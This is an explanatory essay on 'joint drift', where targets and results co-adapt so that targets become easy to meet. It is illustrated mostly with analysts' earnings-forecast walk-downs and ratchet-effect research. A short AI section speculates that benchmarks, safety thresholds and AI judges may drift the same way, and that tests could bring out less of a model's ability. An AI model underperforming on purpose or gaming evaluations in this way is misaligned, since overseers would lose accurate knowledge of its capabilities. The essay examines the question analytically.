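# How evaluated parties and their evaluators drift together toward easy targets: earnings forecasts and AI

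## What joint drift is and how to recognise it

Joint drift is a repeated process in which a target and a result adjust to each other so that the evaluated party reliably meets the target, and both it and its evaluator gain from the pass. The idea comes from the stock market, where companies publish their profits every quarter, analysts forecast those profits beforehand, and investors compare the two numbers. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) recounts that regulators and the business press have often accused companies and analysts of playing an "earnings-guidance game", in which forecasts start high, then come down before the announcement to a number the company can beat. The same suspicion can arise about AI developers, because they also face targets that other people set and judge.

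### One quarter at a pump maker

A hypothetical pump company is listed on an American exchange. In late April it will announce its earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) for the quarter from January to March. In early January, five analysts, who study companies for investors, forecast 103, 105, 106, 107 and 110 cents. The consensus forecast is the mean or median of analysts' current forecasts, and the median here is 106 cents.

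In mid-February the finance chief tells an investor conference that freight is costing more than planned, and the consensus falls to 102 cents. In late March the company mentions in a press release that two large orders will ship in April instead of March. The five forecasts are now 97, 98, 98, 99 and 101 cents, with a median of 98. The company then reports earnings of 100 cents. Journalists report that it beat expectations by two cents, and the shares rise.

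The result of 100 cents beat the March forecast but fell short of the January one. Finance researchers express this as a forecast error, the result minus the forecast, so the pump maker's error went from minus 6 cents to plus 2. Richardson and colleagues also divide the error by the share price, so that they can compare companies with very different share prices. At a share price of $50, the pump maker's error went from minus 0.12% to plus 0.04%. A walk-down is a revision of forecasts from above the eventual result to at or below it as the announcement nears.

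The conference remark and the press release were both guidance, meaning information a company gives, publicly or privately, that moves analysts' forecasts. *Financial Guidance*, from the Swiss exchange operator SIX, uses the word more narrowly, for a company's official financial projections, which it recommends as a "proven method to manage investors' expectations". Only about a fifth of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index now offer regular projections, down from half in 2004, according to Kiplinger's *Why You Should Pay Attention to Company Guidance*. A passing remark about freight would not count as a projection, but it can move a forecast just as well.

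Companies care how their profits compare with analysts' forecasts because investors do. Kiplinger describes a day in late October when General Motors reported a 50% fall in profit and its shares rose nearly 15%, while Netflix reported a rise in profit of nearly 8% and its shares fell 10%. General Motors had beaten the analysts' forecasts and Netflix had missed them.

In this example, the pump maker is the evaluated party, meaning the company, developer or model whose result someone compares with a target. The analysts are the evaluator, meaning whoever sets the target or judges whether the result met it. The target is the consensus just before the announcement, and the result is the 100 cents.

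### Three things that look similar

We can't tell from one quarter whether the pump maker's case was joint drift. Freight may really have cost more, and honest analysts also revise their forecasts toward the truth as they learn more. But honest analysts' final forecasts should be above the result about as often as below it. If final forecasts are slightly below the result quarter after quarter at many companies, learning alone can't explain the pattern. Researchers have documented such walk-downs in company records, though they disagree about the cause.

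A reliable pass can also happen without joint drift, most simply through real improvement. Suppose the consensus stays at 106 cents all quarter and the company earns 108 because its pumps have a redesigned motor that costs less to build.

In one-sided gaming, the evaluated party raises its score on a target that the evaluator leaves unchanged, without a matching rise in what the target is meant to measure. For example, a company has to estimate future costs such as warranty claims and set money aside for them. If it sets aside too much in a good year, it can release the surplus in a bad one and report it as profit. Arthur Levitt (1998), then chairman of the American market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, called these surpluses "cookie jar reserves" in his speech *The "Numbers Game"*. If the analysts had kept their consensus forecast at 106 cents and the business had earned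 only 100, the pump maker could have met the forecast by taking six cents from its reserves. Levitt also illustrated why a company might do this with the case of a large American firm that missed its forecast by a penny and lost more than 6% of its stock value in a day.

The ratchet effect instead makes targets harder, because good results raise the next target. This gives the evaluated party a reason to hold back. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) described using current performance to help set future targets as almost universal in economic planning. In the pump factory, head office might set a quota of 100 pumps a week and raise the next quota by half of any excess. Head office gains nothing from an easy quota here. A week of 110 pumps would earn the manager a bonus now but a quota of 105 from then on, so the manager may well decide to make 101.

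Real cases can mix these. The pump maker might talk the consensus down to 102 and draw the last two cents from its cookie-jar reserves. It might also hide part of the profit from a very good quarter and beat the forecast by only a small margin, for fear that a bigger beat would ratchet up what analysts expect next time.

### Five signs

Five signs help to tell joint drift from the rest.

1. The target moves. This means more than a number going down. An analyst who hears good news and leaves the forecast alone has also made it easier to beat, a route described in Chicago Booth's *How to Listen for the Hidden Data in Earnings Calls*. What matters is how hard the target is, given what the evaluator knows.
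2. It moves toward what the evaluated party is about to deliver. A pump maker heading for 100 cents sees the forecast settle at 98 or 99. A forecast that fell to 80, or that fell equally for companies with good and bad quarters ahead, would suggest general gloom.
3. The evaluator gains from a pass. Analysts depend on managers for information, and their employers may hope to win banking business from the same company.
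4. The movement is stronger where that gain, or the evaluated party's gain, is larger. If the pump maker's managers plan to sell shares in May, the forecast should fall further below the result than in a quarter when they plan to sell nothing.
5. An independent yardstick does not show the same success. An independent yardstick is a measure of the same quality that neither the evaluated party nor the evaluator can move.

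The first two are weak evidence even together. Forecasters with nobody to please may also start too high and come down, for instance if slumps are harder to foresee than booms. *Forecast Walk-Downs and Strategic Incentives for Bias* (Patatoukas, Yezegel and Zeng, 2018) proposes this explanation for forecasts of national economic growth. A gain for the evaluator adds a motive, but the evaluator may not have acted on it.

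The link between movement and gain is stronger evidence, because honest learning would not obviously make forecasts fall further when managers are about to sell shares. But managers may sell because unexpected good news has lifted the share price, in which case the news caused both the earnings beat and the sale. Richardson and colleagues raise this possibility, and regard a switch from too-high to too-low forecasts before a sale as a stricter test than a low final forecast.

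| Pattern | The target | Does the evaluator gain from a pass? | What an independent yardstick shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint drift | Moves toward the coming result | Yes | Less success than the target suggests |
| Real improvement | May stay or move | Possibly | The same success |
| One-sided gaming | Stays put | Not necessarily | Less success than the target suggests |
| Ratchet effect | Rises after good results | Not necessarily | Results below what the party could achieve, if the yardstick captures ability |

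An independent yardstick is probably the most useful of the five signs and the hardest to obtain. It is not clear what the pump maker could use, because its managers have some control over reported profit and can speed up or delay even customers' cash payments.

Each American state runs its own school tests and chooses its own pass mark, but a sample of pupils in every state also takes a federal test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Oklahoma reported that the share of fourth graders who were proficient in reading rose by 24 points between 2022 and 2024. The state had lowered its standard in the meantime and did not mention this when it released the scores. On the federal test, its reading proficiency fell over the same period, according to FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States*. In Tennessee, reading proficiency rose by 7 points on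 the state's own test, and the federal results followed the same trend. Real improvement should look roughly like this, although FutureEd leaves open whether the state's reading reforms caused it. The Oklahoma case shows that a separate test can expose an easier target, but it does not establish joint drift, which would require evidence that the two sides repeatedly adjusted to each other.

A change in one measure without a matching change in the other is more informative than a standing gap between them. Virginia counted 72% of its eighth graders as proficient in reading, more than double the share on the federal test, but the gap could simply reflect two definitions of "proficient". NCES, the federal statistics agency that compares the standards, warns in *About the NAEP State Mapping Analyses* that the tests serve different purposes and that its findings are not evidence of a deficiency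 in either.

### No plot needed

The pump maker and its analysts can drift together without conspiring. The finance chief mentions real freight costs but not a strong month for spare parts. Each analyst wants to avoid looking foolish in April. The company stops returning calls from the analyst who forecast 110 cents, and that analyst switches to covering another industry. Losing that forecast would lower January's median from 106 cents to 105.5, even with the other four forecasts unchanged.

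In his speech, Levitt spoke of a "game of nods and winks", which suggests that the participants knew what they were doing. He also described pressures that were "almost self-perpetuating": companies want to meet the forecasts, analysts want guidance from companies to make them, and auditors who want to keep their clients are reluctant to get in the way. These pressures are enough to produce joint drift. They are also easier to investigate than intentions or private conversations, which outsiders can rarely observe. Richardson and colleagues could observe neither, so they used forecast revisions and share sales. The five signs likewise concern what people do and what they stand to gain.

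Meeting a target does not by itself show whether the target has become easier, because a high pass rate can accompany a rising target. By early November 2026, 84% of the S&P 500 companies that had published third-quarter results had beaten the earnings forecasts, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026). The five-year average is 78% (MarketWatch, *Profit surprises are normalizing*, 2026). Yet analysts had raised their combined estimate for that quarter by 1.2% during July and August, months in which they usually cut it, as Butters (2026) found in *Analysts Increasing EPS Estimates for S&P 500 Companies For 2nd Straight Quarter*. Some individual forecasts surely fell, and September may have looked different.

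### The question about AI

In AI, the evaluated party is a developer or one of its models. The evaluator may be a benchmark designer, an outside testing group or an AI judge, which is a model that scores or approves another model's output. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. One example is GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

Developers and regulators use capability evaluations, which test what a system can do, to decide whether it is safe to release, and businesses use them to decide whether it can take over a task (*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, 2025). But the American standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

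The comparison with earnings forecasts is not exact. An analyst forecasts one company's earnings and can revise the forecast on any day of the quarter. A benchmark's tasks normally stay fixed while many developers attempt them, so the target moves mainly when someone revises the benchmark, replaces it or chooses to report a different one. Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best models all score too close to the maximum score to be distinguished. Designers then have a reason to write a harder benchmark, which pushes targets up.

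It is also less obvious in AI evaluation who gains from a pass. A benchmark designer may attract more attention with a test that every model fails. An outside testing group might depend on a developer for access, much as an analyst depends on a finance chief, but dependence alone does not show that the group favours the developer. In safety testing, the developer may even prefer a low score, because it avoids the expense of stronger safeguards if its model stays below a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its safety policy calls for them. An easy target would then be a higher threshold or a test that brings out less of what the model can do.

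Independent measures of AI performance are at least conceivable. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). Hidden data makes it harder to prepare for specific questions, but the test may still not measure the quality that people care about.

AI models may pass their tests partly because tests and results have adjusted to each other in a way that benefits both evaluators and the parties they evaluate. Alternatively, real improvement, one-sided gaming and rising targets may fully explain what people observe. The answer could differ between public benchmarks, safety thresholds and AI judges, and joint drift may be absent from all of them.

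## Theory: why both sides can prefer a target that is easy to meet

An analyst can make a forecast much easier to beat while losing very little accuracy. Suppose that shortly before the announcement, the pump maker's earnings per share follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 cents and a standard deviation of 3 cents. About two results in three would lie between 97 and 103 cents. These numbers are invented for illustration.

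The company has a 50% chance of meeting a forecast of 100 cents and about a 75% chance of meeting a forecast of 98. The lower forecast raises the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) only from 3 cents to about 3.6. Outsiders would find the two-cent bias hard to notice for around two years, because earnings ordinarily vary enough that the average error needs about nine quarters to be two standard errors away from zero.

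### How much an analyst will shade

The shading, b, is the distance between the analyst's honest expectation and the published forecast. The root-mean-square error is √(σ² + b²), where σ is the standard deviation of earnings. Because b is squared, a small amount of shading adds little to the error. The first cent of shading raises the chance of a pass by 13 percentage points and the error by 0.16 cents. The fourth cent raises the chance by only 7 points and the error by 0.76 cents.

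Now suppose the analyst gains an amount k whenever the company meets the forecast, and loses the squared error whatever happens. The analyst then picks the b that maximises

k·Φ(b/σ) − (σ² + b²),

where Φ(b/σ) is the probability of a pass. At the best b, a little more shading gains exactly as much as it costs:

(k/σ)·φ(b/σ) = 2b,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. With no shading the left side is positive and the right side is zero, so an analyst who puts any value at all on a pass will shade at least slightly. As b grows, the left side falls and the right side rises, so the two meet exactly once. A larger k moves the meeting point to a larger b.

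| Value of a pass, k (squared cents) | Shading, b (cents) | Chance of a pass | Root-mean-square error (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 16 | 1 | 63% | 3.2 |
| 38 | 2 | 75% | 3.6 |
| 74 | 3 | 84% | 4.2 |
| 146 | 4 | 91% | 5.0 |

An analyst with a k of 38 values a pass about as much as avoiding a six-cent error. That may be a lot for someone whose reputation depends on accuracy, but the analyst may also need the company's goodwill. *Expectation management through private interactions* (Hu and Li, 2025) studied private meetings between Chinese companies and analysts. At companies with strong reasons to manage expectations, analysts who attended cut their forecasts more than those who did not. Hu and Li attribute this cooperation to the analysts' hopes of better access to management and of underwriting business (paid work selling a company's new shares).

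The company would probably like more shading than the analyst does, because it faces no penalty for an inaccurate forecast. It has some reason for restraint, though, because a forecast that falls too far could lower the share price before the announcement. The two sides need only agree that some shading is better than none. This is not limited to the stock market. Jensen (2003) argues in *Paying People to Lie* that when pay depends on meeting a budget, both superiors and subordinates lie when drawing it up.

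### From one forecast to a sequence

A simple rule describes how a target might move over time:

T(t+1) = T(t) + λ(R − m − T(t)).

T is the target, R is the expected result, and m is the margin by which the evaluator wants the result to clear the target. Each revision closes a share λ, between 0 and 1, of the remaining gap between T and R − m. With R = 100, m = 2 and λ = 0.5, a first forecast of 106 cents falls to 102, 100, 99 and 98.5, and would eventually settle at 98. With the same bell curve as before, the chance of a pass rises from 2% at the first forecast to 25%, 50%, 63% and 69% after the revisions, and would be 75% at 98 cents. The margin m is the shading b from the one-forecast model, so the value the analyst puts on a pass determines where the sequence ends.

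An analyst with no margin would produce a similar sequence of forecasts. With m = 0, the same forecast falls from 106 to 103, 101.5, 100.75 and about 100.4. The two sequences are always less than two cents apart and both fall steeply, so they can be distinguished only by their end points.

*Financial analysts' forecast revisions and managers' reporting behavior* (Beyer, 2008) shows that, in theory, forecasts can tend to fall without becoming easy to meet. The manager in the model dislikes falling short of the forecast and weighs this against the drawbacks of manipulating earnings. The model predicts that the analyst revises downward more often than upward, but that the forecast still exceeds median reported earnings. At least half of all reports would therefore fall short, which is hard to reconcile with an average beat rate of 78%. Something else, such as an analyst who benefits when the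 company meets the forecast, has to explain why final forecasts are easy to meet.

So far the expected result has stayed at 100. But Shore (2023) found that reported earnings respond one for one to analysts' forecasts, mostly through accruals, accounting entries that shift profit between periods. A more cautious assumption is that half of any change in the target feeds through to the result, because a company with an easy forecast saves some profit for later. The target then settles at 96 and the result at 98. In general the target settles at 100 − m/(1 − ρ), where m is the analyst's margin and ρ is the share that feeds through. The analyst still wants a margin of only two cents, but the target falls by four because each side's adjustment gives the other a reason to adjust again. As ρ approaches 1, the formula puts no limit on the fall, but accruals could not sustain a large fall for long,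 because profit saved in one quarter has to be reported in another.

### When good results raise the target

The ratchet effect comes from the same rule with m = 0, when the evaluated party chooses its result knowing that the next target will move toward it. Suppose the pump factory's quota now moves up or down each week by half the gap between the quota and that week's output. A manager who makes 110 pumps once and then goes back to 100 faces quotas of 105, 102.5, 101.25 and so on. The amounts above 100 add up to ten pumps. If the bonus is proportional to output minus quota, the manager eventually loses the entire reward for the extra ten pumps through lower bonuses in later weeks.

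Impatience softens this only a little. Let δ be the weight that the manager gives to next week's bonus relative to this week's. The share of the reward that the manager keeps is

(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δλ),

which comes to about 10% when δ is 0.95 and λ is 0.5. If each extra pump is harder to make than the one before, in steady proportion, a manager who would make 110 pumps under a fixed quota will make 101.

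Weitzman modelled the enterprise's problem this way, as a choice over many periods with an explicit rule for how past performance changes targets. *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) uses a simpler version, in which only last period's sales affect the goal, and predicts that effort falls linearly as the ratchet gets stronger. It tests this at a large Chilean drinks company that had let supervisors set goals themselves and then switched to a uniform formula. Salespeople whose supervisors had ratcheted hard gained most from the change, and sales rose by an average of 19% for each standard deviation drop in ratcheting.

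The company's new formula was still a ratchet. It weighted last month's sales at 25%, the two months before at 15% and 10%, and the same month a year earlier at 50%. These weights add up to 100%, so every extra crate sold raised later goals by one crate in total. One salesperson told the union, "I just meet the goals". Under this formula, daily sales were 12% lower when a salesperson had reached 90 to 100% of the monthly goal than when they had reached less than 80%. Past 120% of the goal, daily sales were 27% lower, although the company also capped commission at 125%, which would slow sales near that point anyway.

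Weitzman assumed that the factory knows the rule in advance. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, dropped that assumption as unrealistic. Their planner does not know whether a firm is highly productive, watches its output in one period and then sets new terms for the next. A productive firm that reveals itself loses all its surplus in the second period. It therefore compares the profit it gives up now by imitating an unproductive firm with the profit it can make later if the planner mistakes it for one. When the later profit is large enough, both kinds of firm produce the same low output and the planner cannot tell them apart. The planner can discourage this imitation with a larger first-period bonus, provided that a larger bonus increases the profit the productive firm gives up by imitating.

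Laffont and Tirole (1988) allowed a continuum of ability levels instead of two, and emphasized this kind of concealment more. Bhaskar and Mailath (2020), in *The Curse of Long Horizons*, found that long relationships make the problem worse. In their model, the firm and the worker are both still learning how well a new technology works, and a worker who secretly slacks leaves the firm too pessimistic about the technology. The incentives needed to prevent slacking grow with the length of the relationship, until demanding effort in every period is no longer worthwhile for the firm.

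There is also evidence that the ratchet effect is not universal. In the laboratory experiments in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), competition between firms or between workers nearly eliminated it. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) used nine annual surveys of managers and found that targets rose after good years, but that the managers expected the new targets to be easier to reach. A target can rise and still become easier if the evaluated party's prospects improve faster. The surveys measured perceived difficulty, so they don't show whether the new targets were actually easier.

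### Investors who see through the game

If investors know that analysts shade their forecasts down, they can read a forecast of 98 as 100, so it isn't obvious why a company that meets the forecast should impress them.

*Expectations Management* (Versano and Trueman, 2013) shows how a company can gain from beating a forecast even when everyone is rational. In the model, earnings depend on the lasting quality of the company and the temporary state of its market. The analyst learns about the market and revises the forecast, which investors use to infer the state of the market. For example, suppose investors first expected earnings of 100 cents, the company reports exactly 100, and half of any surprise in quality carries over to the next period. If the analyst's last forecast was 98, investors infer that the market was two cents worse than usual and the company two cents better, so they expect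 an extra cent next period. If the last forecast was 102, they expect a cent less. Of two companies with the same earnings, the one that beat its forecast therefore gets the higher share price.

That gives the manager a reason to talk the analyst's forecast down. In the model, the manager issues one forecast publicly and another privately to the analyst, and can bias either but incurs a penalty for doing so. The manager biases the private forecast downward. Investors cannot see it, so they partly mistake the resulting fall in the analyst's forecast for a sign of bad market conditions. Surprisingly, the manager biases the public forecast upward. Investors can see that one and subtract its direct effect, but they also use it to guess what the manager told the analyst. A high public forecast suggests a high private one, which makes the analyst's low forecast look like a sign of bad market conditions.

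On average the manager gains nothing from guiding downward, because investors allow for the usual bias when they set the price, but a manager who stopped would be worse off. If investors expect guidance to be two cents too low and add two cents back, a manager who honestly forecasts 100 cents seems to expect 102, and earnings of 100 look like a disappointment. Managers therefore keep guiding downward, which gives investors reason to keep assuming they will. Versano and Trueman find that the manager would be better off with a binding commitment not to guide, and could achieve it by giving no public forecast.

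Their model explains why investors pay a premium when a company beats the forecast, but not why companies beat forecasts so often. The analyst is honest and allows for the manager's usual bias, so the forecast equals reported earnings on average and the company beats it only half the time. Frequent beats require an analyst who wants the company to meet the forecast, as in the shading model, or some other cause. The premium also depends on accurate accounting. If the variance of the random error in reported earnings exceeds the variance of company quality multiplied by its persistence, investors use the analyst's forecast mainly to judge what the company really earned. A higher forecast then raises the share price, and the manager reverses both biases.

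Einhorn (2013), in *On the rationale behind the market premium (discount) for meeting or beating*, derives a premium differently, using a model in which the analyst cares only about accuracy and the manager distorts reported earnings. If investors know exactly what the manager wants, they undo the distortion completely, and the forecast no longer matters once earnings are reported. If they are unsure, they can't undo it completely, and the forecast still helps them estimate how large the distortion was.

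Einhorn's other version assumes that investors do know the manager's aims, and that one of them is to report earnings close to the forecast. Suppose reported earnings are 80% true earnings and 20% forecast. A report of 100 cents then implies true earnings of 100.5 cents if the forecast was 98, and 99.5 if it was 102. The premium for beating the forecast comes from investors correcting for the manager's bias, so the company is better off with a low forecast even though investors know about the bias.

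Investors can undo more of the bias when they have other evidence of what the analyst believes. Analysts' later share-price targets and written comments predict the errors in their own earnings forecasts, according to a study described by Washington University in St. Louis. An attentive investor could use these to correct the forecast. But price targets also make it easier for analysts to shade their forecasts, since an analyst can tell clients the truth through the target while leaving the company an easy earnings number to beat. Barth, Landsman and colleagues attribute about 66% of the excess of small beats over small misses to this sort of strategic behaviour by analysts in *Are Analyst Forecast Errors Really Kinky?*

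Reducing private contact between managers and analysts would work more directly. In the 2015 revision of their paper, Versano and Trueman find that less of this contact weakens the motive for both biases and makes prices more accurate. American regulators restricted it with Regulation Fair Disclosure.

### What stops the drift

Fixing the target in advance sets λ to zero. The target then stays at its starting value whatever the company hints, and a factory manager keeps the full reward for extra output. The evaluator can still shade the target on the day it is set, but setting it early reduces the shading. If the announcement is still far off and the standard deviation of earnings is 10 cents, an analyst with a k of 38 shades by about 0.7 cents, which gives the company only a 53% chance of meeting the target. If the standard deviation is 1 cent, the same analyst shades by 1.7 cents and the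 chance is 96%.

The promise is hard to keep. Bojilov and colleagues estimate that ending supervisors' ratcheting would have raised sales by 34 to 39%, but they treat this as an upper bound because no company can credibly promise never to use what it has learned about its staff. A fixed target may also be wrong. If the target were fixed at 106 cents, the pump maker would almost always miss it, however well it was run, and would have a strong reason to draw on its cookie-jar reserves.

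Paying the evaluator for accuracy makes k smaller relative to the penalty for error. If the penalty doubles, shading in the example falls from 2 cents to about 1.2, and the chance of a pass falls from 75% to 65%. Shading disappears entirely only if k is zero. If the best information comes from the company itself, the policy could also raise k, because an analyst paid for accuracy has a new reason to keep the finance chief happy. Paying for accuracy works best where the evaluator can be accurate without the evaluated party's help.

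An independent yardstick, Z, can take the place of the evaluated party's own result in the revision rule:

T(t+1) = T(t) + λ(Z − T(t)).

The company's guidance and the analyst's preferred margin no longer affect the target. The ratchet also disappears, because a good week no longer raises the manager's own quota. In practice the yardstick may be only partly independent of the manager's own output. If head office bases quotas on the average output of ten factories, ten extra pumps at one of them will cost its manager one pump's worth of later bonus instead of ten. The business school IESE (2015) describes a five-year study of a company with hundreds of branches, which found that targets worked best when they took account of how other employees in similar roles performed. The protection fails if the ten managers agree to hold back output, or if their factories face such different conditions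 that the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

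## What company records show about forecasts that fall before results

Richardson and colleagues found that American analysts' forecasts from 1984 to 2001 fell toward companies' results in both the 1980s and the 1990s, but that the typical forecast ended up below the result only in the 1990s. If analysts start out too optimistic and learn as they go, that could explain the fall. It doesn't easily explain why forecasts fell below the results, or why this began in the 1990s.

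### Past the result by a cent

Richardson and colleagues took individual analysts' forecasts from a commercial database. They computed each company's median forecast for every two-week block before a quarterly announcement and every 30-day block before an annual one. They measured how far each median was from the earnings the company reported, again as a percentage of the share price.

The median forecast of annual earnings started too high in every part of the period and then came down. In 1984–88 and 1989–91 it never fell below the result. In 1992–94 it fell below the result about two months before the announcement, and in 1995–97 and 1998–2001 about three months before. Quarterly forecasts also ended below the result only in the 1990s. Richardson and colleagues quote a 1998 *Business Week* article that put the starting forecasts for S&P 500 companies 5 to 8% above eventual earnings. By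 that measure, the pump maker's first consensus of 106 cents against earnings of 100 would have been ordinary.

From 1992 on, the median error of the last forecasts was one cent, a trivial amount of profit but enough to turn a missed forecast into a beaten one. The first two of the five signs are therefore present, because the target moved and ended up just below what the company was about to report. The pattern held when Richardson and colleagues used mean errors instead of medians. It also held among companies that existed throughout the period, so a changing mix of listed companies does not explain it.

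### Insiders about to sell

Managers who plan to sell shares just after an announcement have more to gain than usual from results that beat the forecast. Richardson and colleagues examined share trades by directors and officers in the 20 trading days after each quarterly announcement. These insiders sold more shares than they bought in 35,287 company-quarters and did not in 18,366.

The final forecast was at or below the result in 66% of quarters with net selling and 54% of other quarters. When the first forecast of the quarter was too high, the final one was at or below the result 27% of the time with net selling and 21% without. Richardson and colleagues call the quarterly differences modest and say the differences were larger for annual forecasts.

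Part of the gap arises because profitable, growing companies beat forecasts more often anyway. Companies with net insider selling were larger and faster-growing, and they made a profit in 90% of quarters, against 84% for the rest. With size, growth and profitability held constant, a switch was still 21% more likely when insiders went on to sell. It was also 6% more likely when the company went on to issue new shares worth a tenth of its market value.

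This is the fourth sign, that the movement is stronger where someone gains more from it. Even the switch from forecasts that are too high to ones that are too low doesn't fully rule out the possibility that managers simply sell after good luck. If analysts overreact to bad news in mid-quarter, their forecasts will switch this way without any help from the company. The shares will then rise on the surprise, and managers may take the opportunity to sell.

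### A rule change in 1991

Until May 1991, an American executive who exercised stock options had to hold the shares for six months or hand the profit to the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission then began counting the six months from the day the company granted the options, so executives could exercise options more than six months old and sell the shares immediately. More companies were also banning insiders from trading just before an earnings announcement, and 80% had such bans by 1997. Together, these changes concentrated sales in the days just after an announcement, so managers knew well in advance when a high share price would be worth most to them.

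Forecasts first ended below results in 1992–94, which fits a drift toward easy targets. The timing also counts against explanations based on something constant, such as analysts' general tendency to start out hopeful.

But the timing is not enough to identify the rule as the cause. The rule applied to all listed companies at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with, and other incentives changed over the same years. The average value of chief executives' stock options rose by more than 680% between 1980 and 1994, while their salaries and bonuses rose by 97%. Forecasts also became much easier for investors to look up after First Call, a company that collects them, put its service on the web in 1994.

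Insiders also did not become much more likely to sell. They were net sellers after 67% of announcements in 1984–88, 67% in 1992–94 and 61% in 1998–2001. The average value of their net sales did grow, from about $0.5 million to $1.8 million per quarter, partly because share prices rose. A better test of the rule would compare companies whose managers held many exercisable options in 1991 with those whose managers held few.

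### What a beat is worth

A walk-down benefits a company only if its shares gain more from beating the last forecast than they lose when the forecast falls. Bartov, Givoly and Hayn (1999), in *The Rewards to Meeting or Beating Earnings Expectations*, tested this on about 76,000 company-quarters from 1983 to 1997. Among companies whose results differed from the quarter's first forecast by similar amounts, those that beat the last forecast returned almost three percentage points more over the quarter than those that missed it, adjusted for market movements. Among companies that reported exactly what analysts had first forecast, shares gained 1.0% if the last forecast was too low and lost 0.3% if it was too high.

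The reason seems to be that investors reacted about twice as strongly to a surprise at the announcement as to a forecast revision of the same size (coefficients of 1.54 and 0.73). The pump maker's forecast fell by eight cents and the company then beat it by two, for an estimated effect of −8 × 0.73 + 2 × 1.54, or about −2.8. If the forecast had stayed at 106 cents, the company would have missed it by six, for an estimated effect of −6 × 1.54, or about −9.2. On these averages, the walk-down spares shareholders about 70% of the loss.

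Individual companies can do much worse. The chicken producer Pilgrim's Pride lowered its earnings guidance before the market opened on January 3, 2006, and its shares fell by more than 20% that day. Rees and Twedt (2010) describe the case in their study of whether lowering expectations is worth the cost.

Researchers disagree about whether beating a forecast raises the share price more than missing it lowers the price. According to Richardson and colleagues, Skinner and Sloan (2002) found that a miss lowers the price by more than a beat of the same size raises it, especially at fast-growing companies. Bartov and colleagues found that, for each cent of earnings, share prices reacted more to beats than to misses. Their returns cover the whole quarter, so they include the reaction to earlier forecast revisions. Downing and Sharpe (2003) doubt that there is any benefit. Using what they describe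 as a more general method, they found that the timing of earnings news did not increase returns, and that in many cases a company's attempt to talk expectations down was counterproductive.

Some of the disagreement may come from treating all beats alike. Teoh, Yang and Zhang (2008), in *The Earnings Numbers Game*, sorted 122,053 company-quarters from 1984 to 2006 by whether the first and last forecasts were each above the result. The examples in the table assume a result of 100 cents. The early shares cover the mid-1980s in the two middle rows and 1984–94 in the others.

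| First and last forecast | Outcome | Early share of quarters | Share in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106, then 98 (walk-down) | Beat | 17% | Under 15% |
| 97, then 98 (low throughout) | Beat | About 30% | About 55% |
| 106, then 102 (high throughout) | Miss | Over 40% | About 20% |
| 98, then 102 (walk-up) | Miss | 9% | About 6% |

The fair comparison for a company with a walk-down is one whose forecast also started too high but stayed there. In 1984–94, the walk-down companies' shares did better by an average of 2.5 percentage points over the quarter. They had a significant advantage in only one of the six years from 1995 to 2000, and none in 2001–06. Investors had apparently learned to give less weight to results that beat a forecast after a walk-down.

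Later share returns support this. Share prices usually keep moving in the direction of an earnings surprise for some months. Among companies whose forecasts stayed on one side of the result, an investor who bought shares with the largest positive surprises and bet against those with the largest negative ones gained about 5% or 6% over the next quarter. Among companies whose forecasts had switched sides, the same strategy gained almost nothing in 1984–94, 2.2% in 1995–2000 and 4.0% in 2001–06. Teoh and colleagues interpret the missing gain in the early years as the correction of an overreaction that later shrank. Bartov and colleagues looked for a reversal over periods of up to three years and found none, but they did not compare walk-downs with companies whose forecasts stayed too high.

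Walk-downs were most common in 1995–2000, occurring in over 25% of quarters, even though the reward had mostly gone by then. Managers may have been slow to notice. They may also have felt unable to stop, as in Versano and Trueman's model, where investors expect downward guidance and penalise a manager who doesn't give it.

### How the forecast moves

Companies can lower analysts' forecasts by issuing public guidance. *Expectations Management and Beatable Targets* (Cotter, Tuna and Wysocki, 2006) examined guidance from 1995 to 2001 and found that managers were more likely to give it when analysts' first forecasts were too high. In an earlier version of the paper, which Richardson and colleagues cite, the switch to low forecasts was concentrated around the release of managers' own forecasts. This links the drop to the company's actions. But guidance meant only to correct an honest mistake would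 also come when forecasts are too high, so the important question is whether forecasts end up close to the actual results or below them.

Bartov and colleagues tested whether forecast revisions did more than reflect news. If they only reflected news, forecasts that started too high should end up too low about as often as forecasts that started too low end up too high. In their sample, 36% of the forecasts that started too high ended at or below the result, while 16% of those that started at or below it ended too high. The gap grew from 10 percentage points in 1983–93 to 32 in 1994–97.

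The test is flawed because it counts an exact match between the final forecast and the result as a pass. If every analyst knew the exact result by the end, all the forecasts that had started too high would count as switches and none of the others would, even though nobody had shaded a forecast. There were nearly 4,000 exact matches among the forecasts that started too high and came down. Without them, the 36% would fall to roughly 25%, still well above 16%. Exact matches also rose from 12% to 19% of all quarters, which may explain some of the growth in the gap.

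A forecast can also become easier to beat by not rising when good news arrives. Berger, Ham and Kaplan studied one form of this, in which analysts put good news only into their price targets and comments. Suppose the pump maker's consensus is 98 cents when it wins an order worth three cents a share. An honest forecast would rise to 101 cents, so a consensus that stays at 98 is three cents easier to beat. A database of forecasts would show no revision. Teoh and colleagues would count the quarter among those with forecasts that were low throughout, a group that grew from about 30% of quarters to 55%. Counts of walk-downs may therefore miss a good part of the drift.

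Private contact is the hardest route to observe. The best evidence comes from China, where Hu and Li had records of who attended companies' private meetings. Analysts who attended cut their forecasts more than those who didn't. Public news can't easily explain the difference, since every analyst could see it. But analysts choose which meetings to attend, and those who expect to revise their forecasts may be more eager to go.

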